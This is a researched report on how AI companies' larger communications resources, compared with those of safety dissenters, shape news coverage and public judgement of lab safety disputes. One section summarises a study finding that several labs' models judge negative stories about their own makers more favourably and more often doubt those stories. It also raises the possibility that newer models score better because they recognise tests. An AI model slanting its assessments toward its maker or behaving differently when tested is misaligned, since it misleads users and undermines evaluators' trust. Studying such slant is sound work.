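# How unequal means of communication shape public judgement of safety disputes inside AI labs

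## What is a safety dispute inside an AI lab, and what can each side use to make its case?

A safety dispute inside an AI lab is a disagreement among the people who run, staff or govern an AI company over whether it handles the dangers of its systems responsibly. This report covers the labs that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). A dispute may concern a single decision, such as the release of a model, or the direction of the whole company. The two sides are the company's executives and its safety dissenters, meaning current or former employees or directors who object to how it handles safety.

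Most of these disputes stay inside the lab. When one becomes public, citizens and lawmakers have to judge events they did not see from the two sides' accounts. The sides differ in communications capacity, meaning the staff, money, access to reporters, channels of its own and legal freedom that a party has for making its case in public.

In an invented example, a company called Larkfield plans to release a model in June. Its testers find that the model gave usable help with a cyberattack in 4 of 50 trials, and the head of testing asks for a two-month delay. The executives add a filter and rerun the trials. The model gives usable help in 1 of 50, and they release it on schedule. The head of testing resigns and posts that Larkfield "shipped a model it knew was dangerous". Larkfield replies that the model "met every requirement of our safety policy".

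Both sentences could be true. To judge between them, a reader would want to know how hard the trials were, what the policy required, whether anyone had rewritten it in May, and whether the drop from four failures to one was luck, which it easily could be with only 50 trials. Larkfield has this information, but the model, the memos and the test results are confidential. The company has ordinary commercial and security reasons to keep them confidential, whether or not they would embarrass it.

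Real disputes also mix claims that outsiders can check with claims they can't. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), an article in Fortune, reports an August 2024 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April. He said that only about 16 of some 30 staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work) were still there. An outsider could check part of that, because resignations leave traces and the article lists names. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on research about AGI risk and the growing influence of communications and lobbying staff over what the company published. Only OpenAI's internal messages could settle that. A spokesperson answered that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate, which neither confirmed nor refuted either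 claim. If Kokotajlo was right about the communications staff, and there is only his word for it, such a department can affect which evidence becomes public as well as how the company describes it.

### The parties and the routes to the public

Executives usually speak for the company. The board can dismiss them, and at some labs it has a legal duty to a mission as well as to shareholders. Safety staff test the models and study how to control them, but most never speak publicly. Investors want growth but also fear scandal. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test models under agreements with the companies that may limit what they can publish. Job titles do not always determine which side people take. A director can dissent, and an employee can agree with a departing critic but stay at the company.

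The public learns about a dispute in several ways. The company can issue an official statement or talk to reporters. Someone can leak a document. A departing employee can publish a resignation letter, now often as a string of posts on X. Lawsuits and testimony are slower, but they are the only channels through which a court or a legislature can compel people to produce documents or answer under oath. The best evidence therefore tends to arrive months or years after most people have made up their minds.

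Readers need three journalism terms to understand the results. A source who speaks "on the record" lets the reporter quote the words and name the speaker. "On background" usually means that the reporter may use the information but must identify the source only by an agreed description, such as "a person familiar with the matter" (newsrooms differ on the details). An "exclusive" is a story that one outlet gets before the others. Even a very short article can combine on-the-record and background sources. In Axios' *OpenAI comms chief Hannah Wong to depart the company* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its applications chief, Fidji Simo, praise Wong on the record, while news of the search for a successor comes from "a source familiar with the situation". A reader cannot tell whether the company authorized that source to speak.

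### Staff and money

The labs' communications departments have grown quickly. OpenAI's grew from about eight people to more than 50 under Wong, its communications chief (TechRadar, *OpenAI's communication chief steps down*). Anthropic's grew from about 20 people in May 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic to rapidly expand communications team*, 2025) to about 80 by February 2026 (Angelo, *Tech giants are shelling out up to $400K for AI evangelists*, 2026). Both companies have advertised communications jobs at up to $400,000 a year. The median American public relations specialist earned $74,750 in May 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Public Relations Specialists*). Angelo also reports that technology companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, spent more than $10 million on advertising slots for the 2026 Super Bowl.

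A dissenter typically has no staff. Wong's department had 80 people, but they also handled events, brand design, internal communications and social media. Much of the money AI companies spend on communications goes to selling products; Anthropic's first Super Bowl commercial, for example, mocked ChatGPT for carrying advertisements. In a safety dispute, however, a company can call on staff who already know the reporters and can drop other work for a week.

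Publicists also outnumber journalists in the economy at large, though the ratio varies by source. BuzzStream's *How Many Journalists Are There in the US?* (2026), a post by a firm that sells software to publicists, compares two official American sources. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' payroll survey found 283,380 public relations specialists and 39,250 journalists in 2025, a ratio of 7.2 to 1. The Census Bureau, which asks households about each person's main job, found 157,466 and 87,160 in 2024, or 1.8 to 1. BuzzStream attributes the gap to freelancers, whom the payroll survey misses. That explains why the Census Bureau counts more journalists but not why it counts so many fewer publicists, which is probably because households and employers describe the same jobs differently.

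The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists* provides a third count, 49,300 journalists in 2024, which includes the self-employed. The trade site Everything-PR (2026) compared that figure with 315,900 publicists and calculated a ratio of 6.4 publicists per journalist.

The trend is also unclear, since the payroll ratio has more than doubled in two decades but the Census ratio has hardly changed since 2018. The Pew Research Center, using payroll data, found 3.2 publicists per reporter in 2004 and 4.6 in 2013. None of these figures is specific to AI, and many publicists work in other fields. Schools and universities employ 14% of American public relations specialists, and government employs another 11%. The ratio is a fair sign that reporters as a group have less time per pitch than they once did, but it is a poor measure of any lab's influence over news coverage.

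### Access to reporters

A company has a steady supply of news that reporters want, such as product launches, appointments and interviews with the chief executive, and it can choose who gets it first. When OpenAI appointed its first chief communications officer, Axios marked its story, *OpenAI names Hannah Wong as chief communications officer* (2024), "exclusive" and explained that "the company told Axios first". This arrangement gives the outlet a lead over its rivals and the company a prominent story published on time. Anthropic's expansion plan of May 2025 went beyond press relations to include programmes for working with influencers and the hiring of journalists and documentary makers.

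Dissenters can also give reporters exclusives. Kokotajlo's count of departures was an exclusive, and it was surely more valuable to a reporter than a personnel announcement. But a person can resign only once, and after that story a former employee has less and less new information to offer, while the company will have another launch next month.

### Channels the company owns

An owned channel is one where a party can publish without persuading an editor. Every lab has a website and social media accounts, and a dissenter can open an X account for free. The two sides differ in what they can pay to add to these channels.

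On 2 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it had bought TBPN, a daily live talk show about technology and business. Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) reports that some people took the news for a late April Fools' joke. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would keep choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions. In Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026), Altman says he does not expect the hosts to go any easier on the company.

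Other terms of the deal work against the show's independence. The show's team reports to Chris Lehane, a former political adviser in the Clinton White House, and Simo wrote that she wanted to use the hosts' talent for communications and marketing outside the programme. TBPN is also winding down its advertising business, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media*, which leaves it more dependent on its owner for money. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Media Expansion* repeats a Financial Times report that the price was in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. For comparison, a staff of 80, all on the top advertised salary of $400,000, would cost $32 million a year. The show's audience is small, but it includes many people who work in, invest in or write about the industry. It is unclear whether the hosts now treat OpenAI more gently,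 but comparing episodes from before and after the sale could answer that.

The largest channel the labs own is their product. OpenAI (2026) reported more than one billion weekly users in August 2026. Some of them will ask a chatbot how to judge a story about the company that built it.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) put 206 negative news stories about seven companies to 21 models, three from each company. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they could not pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Most of the stories came from the New York Times and the link-sharing site Hacker News, and the researchers added some by hand where experts saw gaps or a company had too few. They used 25 prompts, some of which asked for a summary or an accuracy check. One asked whether the story was grounds for a boycott, and another came from a supposed employee who wondered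 whether it supported the case for leaving.

Other language models then graded each answer from 1 to 5 on its tone, its substance and its completeness. Finke and Casper did not tell the graders which model had written the answer. They averaged the three grades into a favourability score, *Y*, and fitted this equation:

$$Y = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_k + \nu_t + \theta_c\,\chi + \epsilon$$

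Here μ is the overall average and ε is noise. The next four terms adjust for a model that is kind to everybody (α), a story that is mild to begin with (β), a lenient grader (γ) and a prompt that invites a soft answer (ν). The term χ is +½ when the story is about the model's own maker and −½ when it is about another company. The extra favour that a company's models show to that company is θ, which Finke and Casper call partiality and scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no favouritism.

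| Company | Partiality (θ) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Chance is a very poor explanation for the first four companies' results (p below 0.00001 after correction for testing seven companies). For Alibaba, Meta and Google there was no sign of favouritism. xAI's score is about four times OpenAI's, or roughly 0.6 of a point compared with about 0.14 on the graders' five-point scale. Nobody would notice a tilt of 0.14 in a single conversation, but it could matter because it repeats across a very large number of them.

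The graders did not favour their own makers, and the result barely changed when Finke and Casper allowed for stories that broke after a model's training data ended. In each of the four companies with a positive result, the newest and most capable model was the least biased, though sometimes by a trivial margin (0.031 for GPT-5.5 against 0.032 for the much older GPT-4o). This might mean that the problem is shrinking, or that newer models are better at recognising a test. The labs have since released newer models. A keyword search for doubts that a story was genuine matched 22% of the Anthropic models' answers about Anthropic and 9% of their answers about other companies. Yet two of these models were the only ones in the study that sometimes warned the user of their conflict of interest.

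The cause is unknown. A company might train its model to protect the company's reputation, either deliberately or by accident, for instance by training on its own employees' writing. Finke and Casper also consider that a model might develop the habit without anyone having trained it to. The experiment showed that xAI's models judged xAI less harshly than other models did, but not which models judged the story correctly. It also included no human readers, so it is evidence of slant in the channel but not direct evidence of what people believe.

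### Speed

A lone dissenter can reach the public faster than a department can. On the evening of 8 September 2026, California time, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) appeared shortly after midnight. It already included a public reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), saying that Coxon was correct. By the next afternoon the Associated Press had a national story, which MPR News ran as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). A day later Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience at 100 million people.

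The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times the figure for Jan Leike, who had resigned as co-head of an OpenAI safety team in 2024. No press office arranged this exposure. X counts every time it displays a post, so the views came from a smaller number of people, who did not necessarily agree with what they saw.

Companies are slower to respond because executives and lawyers have to approve a reply. When Fortune published Kokotajlo's account on 26 August 2024, OpenAI had not answered a request for comment. The magazine added the company's statement a day later, so the first readers saw only one side. Preparation can shorten the delay. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, a marketing trade article about the Coxon affair, advises companies to approve two lines in advance on each sensitive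 subject, so that a reply takes hours instead of days. It also suggests working out beforehand which employees would publicly back a critic. A company can also choose the day of its own announcements.

### Legal freedom to speak

Employees of AI labs sign confidentiality agreements that still bind them after they leave. Some have also faced non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a current or former employer, and OpenAI for a time tied departing employees' shares to accepting such terms. A dissenter may therefore have to keep a claim vague or take a legal risk to make it precise, and readers tend to hold vagueness against the dissenter.

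Executives are less free to speak than they appear. If a lawsuit is likely, their lawyers will tell them to say little, because the other side can use any statement in court. Employment and privacy law also make it risky to explain why someone left, even when the explanation would help the company. For example, a chief executive who believes a critic was about to be fired for poor work generally cannot say so publicly.

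Securities rules add another limit when a company is about to sell shares to the public. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a share offering. The notice was a few sentences long and gave no price or number of shares, because the rule behind it permits little more than the bare fact. Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*, a personal finance blog's guide, describes the months before the public filing as the strictest phase, when even publicity that warms up the market can count as an unlawful offer. These rules are aimed at selling shares, but a cautious lawyer may see little difference between that and a safety argument about the company's main product. The rules do not impose silence, though. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Coxon in public while the offering was in preparation, saying he agreed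 with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building.

### What dissenters have on their side

The dissenter's chief asset is firsthand experience of the lab. A press officer's praise of the company is weak evidence because the officer would offer it whether or not it was deserved. A researcher's criticism is stronger evidence when making it means giving up a well-paid job. Hubinger's reply to Coxon carried weight for a related reason, because it came from a senior employee with strong incentives to keep quiet. But sincere, well-placed people can still be wrong, and a researcher on one team may know little about the rest of the company. Kokotajlo, for example, told Goldman that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes in OpenAI's boardroom.

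Dissenters can also get help from outside the lab. Nonprofits such as The Signals Network offer whistleblowers legal and practical support. Philanthropists, many with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, fund research and advocacy on AI risk. They rarely provide a press officer on the day somebody resigns. Goldman reports that critics of the safety movement say this money drives an excessive focus on AGI risk and leads to laws that stifle innovation. The researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun are among those who think the danger is overhyped. So a dissenter may face sceptical experts with no stake in the dispute, and a company can fairly reply that its critics have backers too. (The *Corporate Loyalty* study had funding from AISST, a student AI safety group at Harvard.)

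### The claim to be tested

The claim is that unequal means of communication shift public belief away from what the full evidence would support. Let *H* be the statement that a company handled a risk irresponsibly, *E* all the existing evidence, and *S* the part that reaches the public. The distortion is the gap between the probability people give *H* after seeing *S* and *P(H | E)*, the probability a careful judge would give it after seeing all the evidence. If the claim is right, the public will on average judge the better-equipped side too favourably, and the error will grow with the inequality.

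Unequal means of communication distort public judgement only if they change what reaches the public and the public fails to allow for the change. If readers discount a company's statements by the right amount, having more publicists gives the company no advantage. If they discount too much, the distortion favours the dissenters. None of this assumes that either side is right. Where the full evidence would clear the company, a widely read resignation thread can mislead people as badly as a press release.

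It would count against the claim that unequal means of communication shape public judgement if dissenters with no resources regularly got as much coverage, and were believed as much, as the companies they criticise. Coxon's thread looks like a case of this, but it is an extreme one, and employees who objected and reached nobody are hard to count. It would also count against the claim if experiments showed that people correct for one-sided evidence without prompting. If documents released years later mostly confirmed what the public had believed at the time, the inequality would have done little harm. Critics could also accept that public opinion moved but argue that it didn't matter, because staff, investors or contracts decided the outcome.

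The archival test is the most direct, but it is mostly unavailable for AI because few of the relevant files are open. Much of the evidence has to come from older corporate scandals, where courts and inquiries have already forced the release of documents.

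## Why do reporters rely on company sources, and how far does this shape the news?

Most people who form a view of a safety dispute get it from the news, and reporters get most of their facts from other people. Source dependence is reporters' reliance on a few regular, usually official, sources for facts and interpretation. Ordinary working conditions are enough to produce it, even when reporters are neither lazy nor biased.

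### How a reporter comes to depend on a company

Suppose a reporter sees the post from Larkfield's former head of testing at three in the afternoon and has to file a story by six. She writes to both sides. Larkfield's press office replies within the hour, but the former head of testing is talking to a lawyer and doesn't reply. At six the reporter has only the post and a longer statement from the company.

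The reporter also needs someone she can quote. If a named spokesperson says the model met every requirement of the safety policy, she can print the claim without vouching for it, because she is reporting only that Larkfield said it. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman argued in *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual* (1972) that newspapers quote people partly to protect themselves from criticism and libel suits. The head of testing is harder to quote in this way because she has just given up her job title.

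Checking the statement would take far more work than printing it. The reporter could read the safety policy if Larkfield has published it. To judge the 50 trials, she would need the logs, an expert to interpret them and perhaps a week, and she might still have no story. Few newsrooms can spare such an expert. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, point out that specialist science and technology reporters are expensive and rare, so editors often give such subjects to generalists, who write less critically about them.

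The reporter also has to think about her next story. Larkfield will launch another model in the autumn and will brief some reporters early. Even without a threat from the company, she can see that a harsh article might lose her the briefing. This is the hardest step to document, because a question that a reporter decides not to ask leaves no record. It also affects some reporters more than others. A court reporter or a freelancer with one big investigation doesn't need launch briefings, and a reporter who relies on tips from unhappy staff has a similar reason to go easy on the staff.

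### Who leads, the reporter or the source?

In the classic study *Reporters and Officials* (1973), the political scientist Leon Sigal examined front-page stories in the New York Times and the Washington Post from 1949 to 1969. Nearly three-fifths of the information came through routine channels, such as press conferences, press releases and official proceedings. About a quarter came from reporters' own initiative, including interviews they sought out. Roughly three-quarters of the sources were government officials.

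Herbert Gans, a sociologist who observed journalists at CBS, NBC, Newsweek and Time, attributed this reliance to efficiency. In *Deciding What's News* (1979), he described reporters returning to people who had been useful before, who could supply a lot of information in one call and whose position made them seem reliable. He likened the relationship to a dance that either partner can lead, though the source usually does.

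Sigal and Gans treat dependence on sources as a work habit, while Stuart Hall and his colleagues thought it gave those sources power. In *Policing the Crisis* (1978), a study of the British panic over mugging, they argued that reporters' wish to be impartial sends them first to the police, the courts and ministers. These institutions become "primary definers", whose first interpretation sets the terms on which everybody else has to argue. Larkfield's statement would do this if it made the dispute about whether the company had followed its policy. A critic who thinks the policy is too weak would then have to change the subject before making that case.

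Philip Schlesinger objected in *Rethinking the Sociology of Journalism* (1990) that officials contradict one another, that some lose their standing, and that outsiders can work to gain it. In a doctoral thesis on British news production from 1979 to 1999, Davis followed this up by asking whether the growth of public relations had favoured some kinds of source over others. His cases include trade unions, which had much less money than employers but sometimes used publicity well, as postal workers did in their 1994 campaign against Post Office privatisation. Williams is less hopeful in *Environmental News Journalism, Public Relations and News Sources*, a later chapter. Activists and publicly funded scientists now use public relations as industry does, but in his account its growth has turned environment reporters further towards official and elite sources.

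Oscar Gandy's *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982) explains this reliance in economic terms. An information subsidy is ready-made material, such as a press release or a briefing, that reduces the work of producing a story. If a story is worth three hours of a reporter's time but would take eight to research from scratch, nobody writes it. If a press office supplies the figures, a chart and an interview, the story takes two hours and gets written, without the company having to persuade the reporter of anything. A dissenter's resignation thread is also a subsidy if it includes dates and documents.

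In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), W. Lance Bennett proposed the indexing hypothesis, which holds that reporters match the range of opinion in the news to the range of disagreement among people with power. He tested it on the New York Times' coverage of American funding for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua in the 1980s. Criticism of the policy in the Times rose and fell with opposition in Congress. It faded when Congress gave way, although polls still showed that most of the public opposed the policy.

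These accounts lead to different predictions about an AI lab. If Hall is right, the company's first version of events should continue to frame the coverage even when its leaders are divided. Bennett's hypothesis implies that reporters would give critics more coverage if directors or famous researchers disagreed, while a junior tester with the same complaint would struggle to get any. If Gandy is right, the side whose usable material takes reporters less time and money to obtain should do better, whatever its rank.

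None of them fits AI perfectly. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) argues that the AI debate is largely driven by events. No election or parliamentary vote sets its timetable, and journalists have more say in debates of that kind.

### Borrowed words and bought influence

The best-known measurement of information subsidies comes from Cardiff University. In *A compromised Fourth Estate* (2008), Lewis, Williams and Franklin searched for the press releases and news agency copy behind British news. Their newspaper sample, also used in *Four rumours and an explanation* (2008), was 2,207 domestic reports in the Guardian, the Times, the Independent, the Telegraph and the Daily Mail.

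The researchers traced 19% of the newspaper reports wholly or mainly to public relations material. Another 22% contained some of it, and in 13% they suspected a press release but couldn't find one. The remaining 46% showed no sign of it. Businesses produced 38% of the public relations material they found, and charities and pressure groups produced 11%.

News agencies were an even larger source of stories. According to a summary by the Euromedia Research Group, 30% of the stories came wholly from wire services or other media and 19% came mainly from them, but newspapers acknowledged this in only about 1%. An agency can therefore pass a rewritten press release to many papers with its origin hidden. The Cardiff team's longer report, *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, links this to workload, since the average national newspaper journalist had come to fill about three times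 as much space over 20 years.

The Cardiff results show that newspaper articles overlapped with press releases and, because the releases came first, that the papers borrowed from them. The results don't establish whether the papers would otherwise have ignored the subject, whether the releases were wrong or whether readers believed them. Reprinting an accurate notice about a hospital closure, for example, doesn't mislead readers.

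*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) paired press releases with the news stories that followed. Of the 32,789 releases that received any coverage, 28,735 (88%) got it from only one outlet, mostly because a wire service republished them or a single editor picked them up. Financial outlets also appeared to prefer releases full of percentages, but this preference disappeared when the researchers excluded outlets that relied heavily on automation or outside contributors. Some of what looks like influence over journalists may therefore be copying that involves little work by any journalist.

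Reporters who challenge a press release have to find material elsewhere. *Do LLMs Plan Like Human Writers* (Spangher, 2024) matched about 250,000 press releases with 650,000 articles and found that the articles that challenged a release more also used more sources. This fits Gandy's account, since every extra source takes time, but it can't show whether reporters sought more sources because they already doubted the release or came to doubt it after consulting them.

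Better evidence of influence comes from finance. Kenneth Ahern and Denis Sosyura, in *Who Writes the News?* (2014), studied American mergers from 2000 to 2008. A company that buys another with its own shares gains if its share price is high while the two sides settle how many shares to exchange. These talks are secret, but later filings reveal when they began, so the researchers could compare a bidder's publicity before and during them. Bidders paying in shares originated substantially more news stories once the talks had started. Their share prices rose while the terms were being settled and then fell back, and the brief rise affected the takeover price.

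In this study, companies sought publicity when they had a motive to, and it cost somebody money. Bidders who pay in cash have far less to gain from the same tactic, so coincidence is a poor explanation. But the study concerns investors and share prices. It shows that a company can time its news effectively when the timing is worth money. That can be true during a safety dispute, but public trust has no daily price from which to measure the effect.

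### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, promised to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. It kept the technology secret, saying it was protecting itself from competitors. In June 2014 Fortune put Holmes on its cover. Roger Parloff, who wrote the article, covered legal affairs and had first taken an interest in a patent case. According to *Bad Blood* (2018), by the Wall Street Journal reporter John Carreyrou, a publicist for the company's lawyer persuaded Parloff that Theranos and its founder were the better story.

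Parloff received a generous information subsidy through long interviews with Holmes and access to a board that included two former secretaries of state. He reported that Theranos offered more than 200 tests without needing a syringe. His article cited many eminent people, but what they knew about the device came largely from Holmes. A researcher counting sources would have rated the article as well sourced, even though Holmes was its only source on the central question.

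Other admiring profiles followed. Ken Auletta's profile in the New Yorker that December included some doubts and called Holmes's description of the chemistry "comically vague". A pathologist who wrote a blog read the profile, thought the claims implausible and tipped off Carreyrou.

Carreyrou relied instead on former employees, among them a former laboratory director, and on internal emails and documents. He also had his blood tested by both Theranos and a conventional laboratory to compare the results. Meanwhile, the company's lawyers pressed some of his sources to keep quiet. His first article appeared in October 2015, 16 months after the Fortune cover. It reported that at the end of 2014 Theranos used its own device for only a small fraction of its tests, 15 by one former senior employee's count, and ran the rest on ordinary machines. Theranos called the claims baseless and blamed "inexperienced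 and disgruntled former employees". In 2016 it voided two years of results from the device, and in January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

Parloff published his account, *How Theranos Misled Me*, in December 2015. He believed the company had misled him deliberately, but he also blamed himself because he had "failed to probe certain exasperatingly opaque answers that I repeatedly received".

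The Theranos case shows that dependence on company sources can create a false belief among intelligent readers and sustain it for more than a year. But a single reporter and a handful of former staff also overturned the account of a company that investors had valued at about $9 billion. Nobody can say how typical the case is. Theranos is famous because it was exposed, and nobody keeps a list of the admiring profiles that were correct, or of the false ones that no reporter revisited.

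Carreyrou could also check part of the story from outside by taking the same blood test elsewhere. Anyone can similarly test a released chatbot, but reporters have no such way to check whether executives overruled their testers in a meeting.

### Who speaks in AI news

The first substantial count of topics and sources in AI news was the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*, which dates from 2018, before ChatGPT, and covered eight months of reporting in six British outlets. Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that nearly 60% of the articles concerned an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry also provided 33% of the separate sources, which was well short of a majority but the largest share, and almost twice as many as universities provided.

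Critics from outside both groups hardly appeared. Kieslich, Lünich and Došenović (2022), in *Ever Heard of Ethical AI*, report that only 4% of articles in the British study, and the same share in a German one, cited anyone from civil society. Few academic voices appeared either. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts* found that the ten most cited AI scholars received 70% of the space given to scholars in 30 years of British and American coverage.

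Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found an even larger share for industry. Of the people quoted in New York Times articles from January to March 2024, 67% worked in commercial technology. This count covered quoted people in one newspaper over three months, while the earlier one covered separate sources across six outlets, so the two figures don't show that industry's share has doubled since 2018. Barakat also noted that the Times called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert" but used no such qualifier for experts who worked in the industry.

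Hernandes and Corsi analysed 3,560 articles from 13 popular Brazilian news outlets, published between July 2023 and February 2024. Of the 20 names that appeared most often, 15 belonged to big technology companies, their products or their leaders. ChatGPT came first with 2,922 mentions, and Sam Altman seventh with 1,070. These counts include mentions in articles that don't quote the company, so an article about the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI adds to OpenAI's total even if it quotes only the newspaper's lawyers.

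To measure how much this matters, Zai and colleagues analysed 1,588 articles from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, published between November 2020 and November 2022, in two ways. Human coders recorded who voiced each interpretation of AI. Journalists accounted for 62.6% of interpretations, business for 13.4%, scientists for 11.5% and politicians for 3.2%. When software counted the people and organisations appearing as the subject of a sentence, politicians came first with 32.8%, and journalists made up only 14.6%. A name count like the Brazilian one is therefore a rough guide to who gets to speak.

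The 62.6% is only partly evidence of independence, because the coders recorded who interpreted the facts, not where the facts came from. A journalist who writes in her own voice that a new model is a breakthrough may have learned everything she knows about it at the launch.

Media attention is also uneven between companies. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), a report by a firm that sells media monitoring, analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 and put Altman's share of the coverage of AI leaders at 33% and that of Anthropic's Dario Amodei at 4%. This could work against a dissenter at OpenAI, because reporters already know Altman well. It could equally help the dissenter, because a dispute with a famous person is more newsworthy.

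### Hostile stories built on company facts

North American coverage of AI is unusually wary, even though companies supply so much of the material. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) assembled 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI and the other 4,000 served as a comparison. They ran each article through two language models to extract its moral, meaning the lesson a reader would take from it.

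North American articles about AI stressed risk, scepticism, greed and exploitation more than articles from other regions did, and progress and cooperation less. They were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. Most of that gap reflected the negative tone of North American news in general, and it shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman allowed for tone. The models rated 33.1% of North American AI articles as negative, against 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions, but the share was even higher for North American articles on other subjects, at 40.8%.

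Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared 5,846 articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. They found that after the launch, experts and political leaders featured more prominently and writers linked AI more closely to danger. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined 42,853 articles from 27 countries and found that 16,312 (38%) reported at least one harm.

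This counts against a simple version of the claim that companies control the news about AI. It is much weaker evidence about source dependence, because Piper and Pearman measured what lesson a story drew, not where its facts came from. A columnist could call Larkfield reckless because its model still gave usable help with a cyberattack in 1 of 50 trials, but Larkfield designed and ran those trials and decided to publish the result. If it had also withheld a memo predicting worse results, even a harshly critical column would not mention it.

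Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, coded the tone and sources of 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. An "invested" source was anyone with a stake in the AI product under discussion, including university researchers who had helped to develop it.

| Whom the article cited | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
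|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested sources | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested sources and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The tone of a story closely matches the sources it quotes, but it isn't clear from the numbers whether the sources shape the tone or reporters choose sources that fit the story they already have in mind. A reporter who already suspects harm will call the company's critics, while one covering a product launch will call the company.

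The 21% in the first row represents 11 articles that cited only invested sources but still emphasised AI's costs. When Vicsek and colleagues read them, they found that the journalists had supplied the criticism themselves. Among articles that cited only invested sources, 38% of those in the New York Times emphasised costs, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal. So a newspaper can be hostile to a company even if it has heard only from people with a stake in the company's product.

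Dissenters reach the leading American papers, but reporters turn to them much less often than to the companies. Former employees appeared in 32 of the 208 articles, while people currently working for a company appeared in 155. The articles citing former employees tended to be critical, with 56% mainly about costs. Some concerned Timnit Gebru, whom Google dismissed as co-lead of its ethical AI team after a dispute.

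A sceptical press may also help a dissenter, because an editor who likes cautionary stories will welcome a resignation letter and may ask too few questions about it.

No published study seems to have counted the sources in news coverage of a safety dispute at an AI lab. The closest studies measure the amount of coverage. The GDELT Project's *Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year* shows that mentions of OpenAI and Altman on American cable news peaked when the board forced him out in November 2023. In Brazil, Hernandes and Corsi found a cluster of 143 articles about his removal and return. Neither study recorded whose account the journalists used.

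A useful count of sources would have to trace each important fact to the person who first supplied it, since five articles that repeat one briefing rely on the same source. It would also have to deal with anonymous sources, whom a researcher often can't assign to either side.

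## Who leaks, for what purpose, and who pays for it?

A leak is a disclosure of confidential information to a reporter. When a news story cites "a person familiar with the matter", that person could be a worried tester or the chief executive's closest aide. Most research on leaks concerns the American government, so it needs some adjusting before it applies to leaks from AI labs.

### Motives

Stephen Hess, a political scientist who had worked in the White House, sorted leaks by motive in *The Government/Press Connection* (1984). An ego leak makes the leaker feel important, and a goodwill leak earns a favour from a reporter. People use a policy leak to help or damage a plan, and an animus leak to settle a grudge. A trial balloon tests how the public or powerful people react to an idea. A whistleblower leak reveals what the leaker sees as an abuse, and Hess thought it was the only type that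 came mainly from career staff.

Hess guessed that ego was the most common motive. The law professor David Pozen notes in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) that former officials and scholars give policy leaks a larger role. He adds counter-leaks, which respond to an earlier disclosure, and accidental leaks. Some apparent leaks involve no leaker, because a good reporter can piece together a secret from details that nobody thought worth hiding.

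Most of these motives could lead to the same sentence in the newspaper. Suppose a story reports that some staff at Larkfield, the invented company, want to delay its June release. A tester might have told the reporter because she thinks the model is dangerous, or the head of a rival project might have done so because he wants the model's computing budget. The executives might have leaked it themselves to see how customers would react to a delay. Knowing the motive would help a reader guess what the source left out, but it wouldn't show whether the sentence was true, since even people with grudges are often accurate.

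### Why leaders put up with leaks

American law lets the government prosecute almost any official who deliberately leaks classified information, and every modern president has condemned leaking. Yet Pozen counts only about a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917. Leaking is not rare. In a Harvard survey from the mid-1980s, 42% of the current and former senior officials who replied said they had at least once thought it appropriate to leak.

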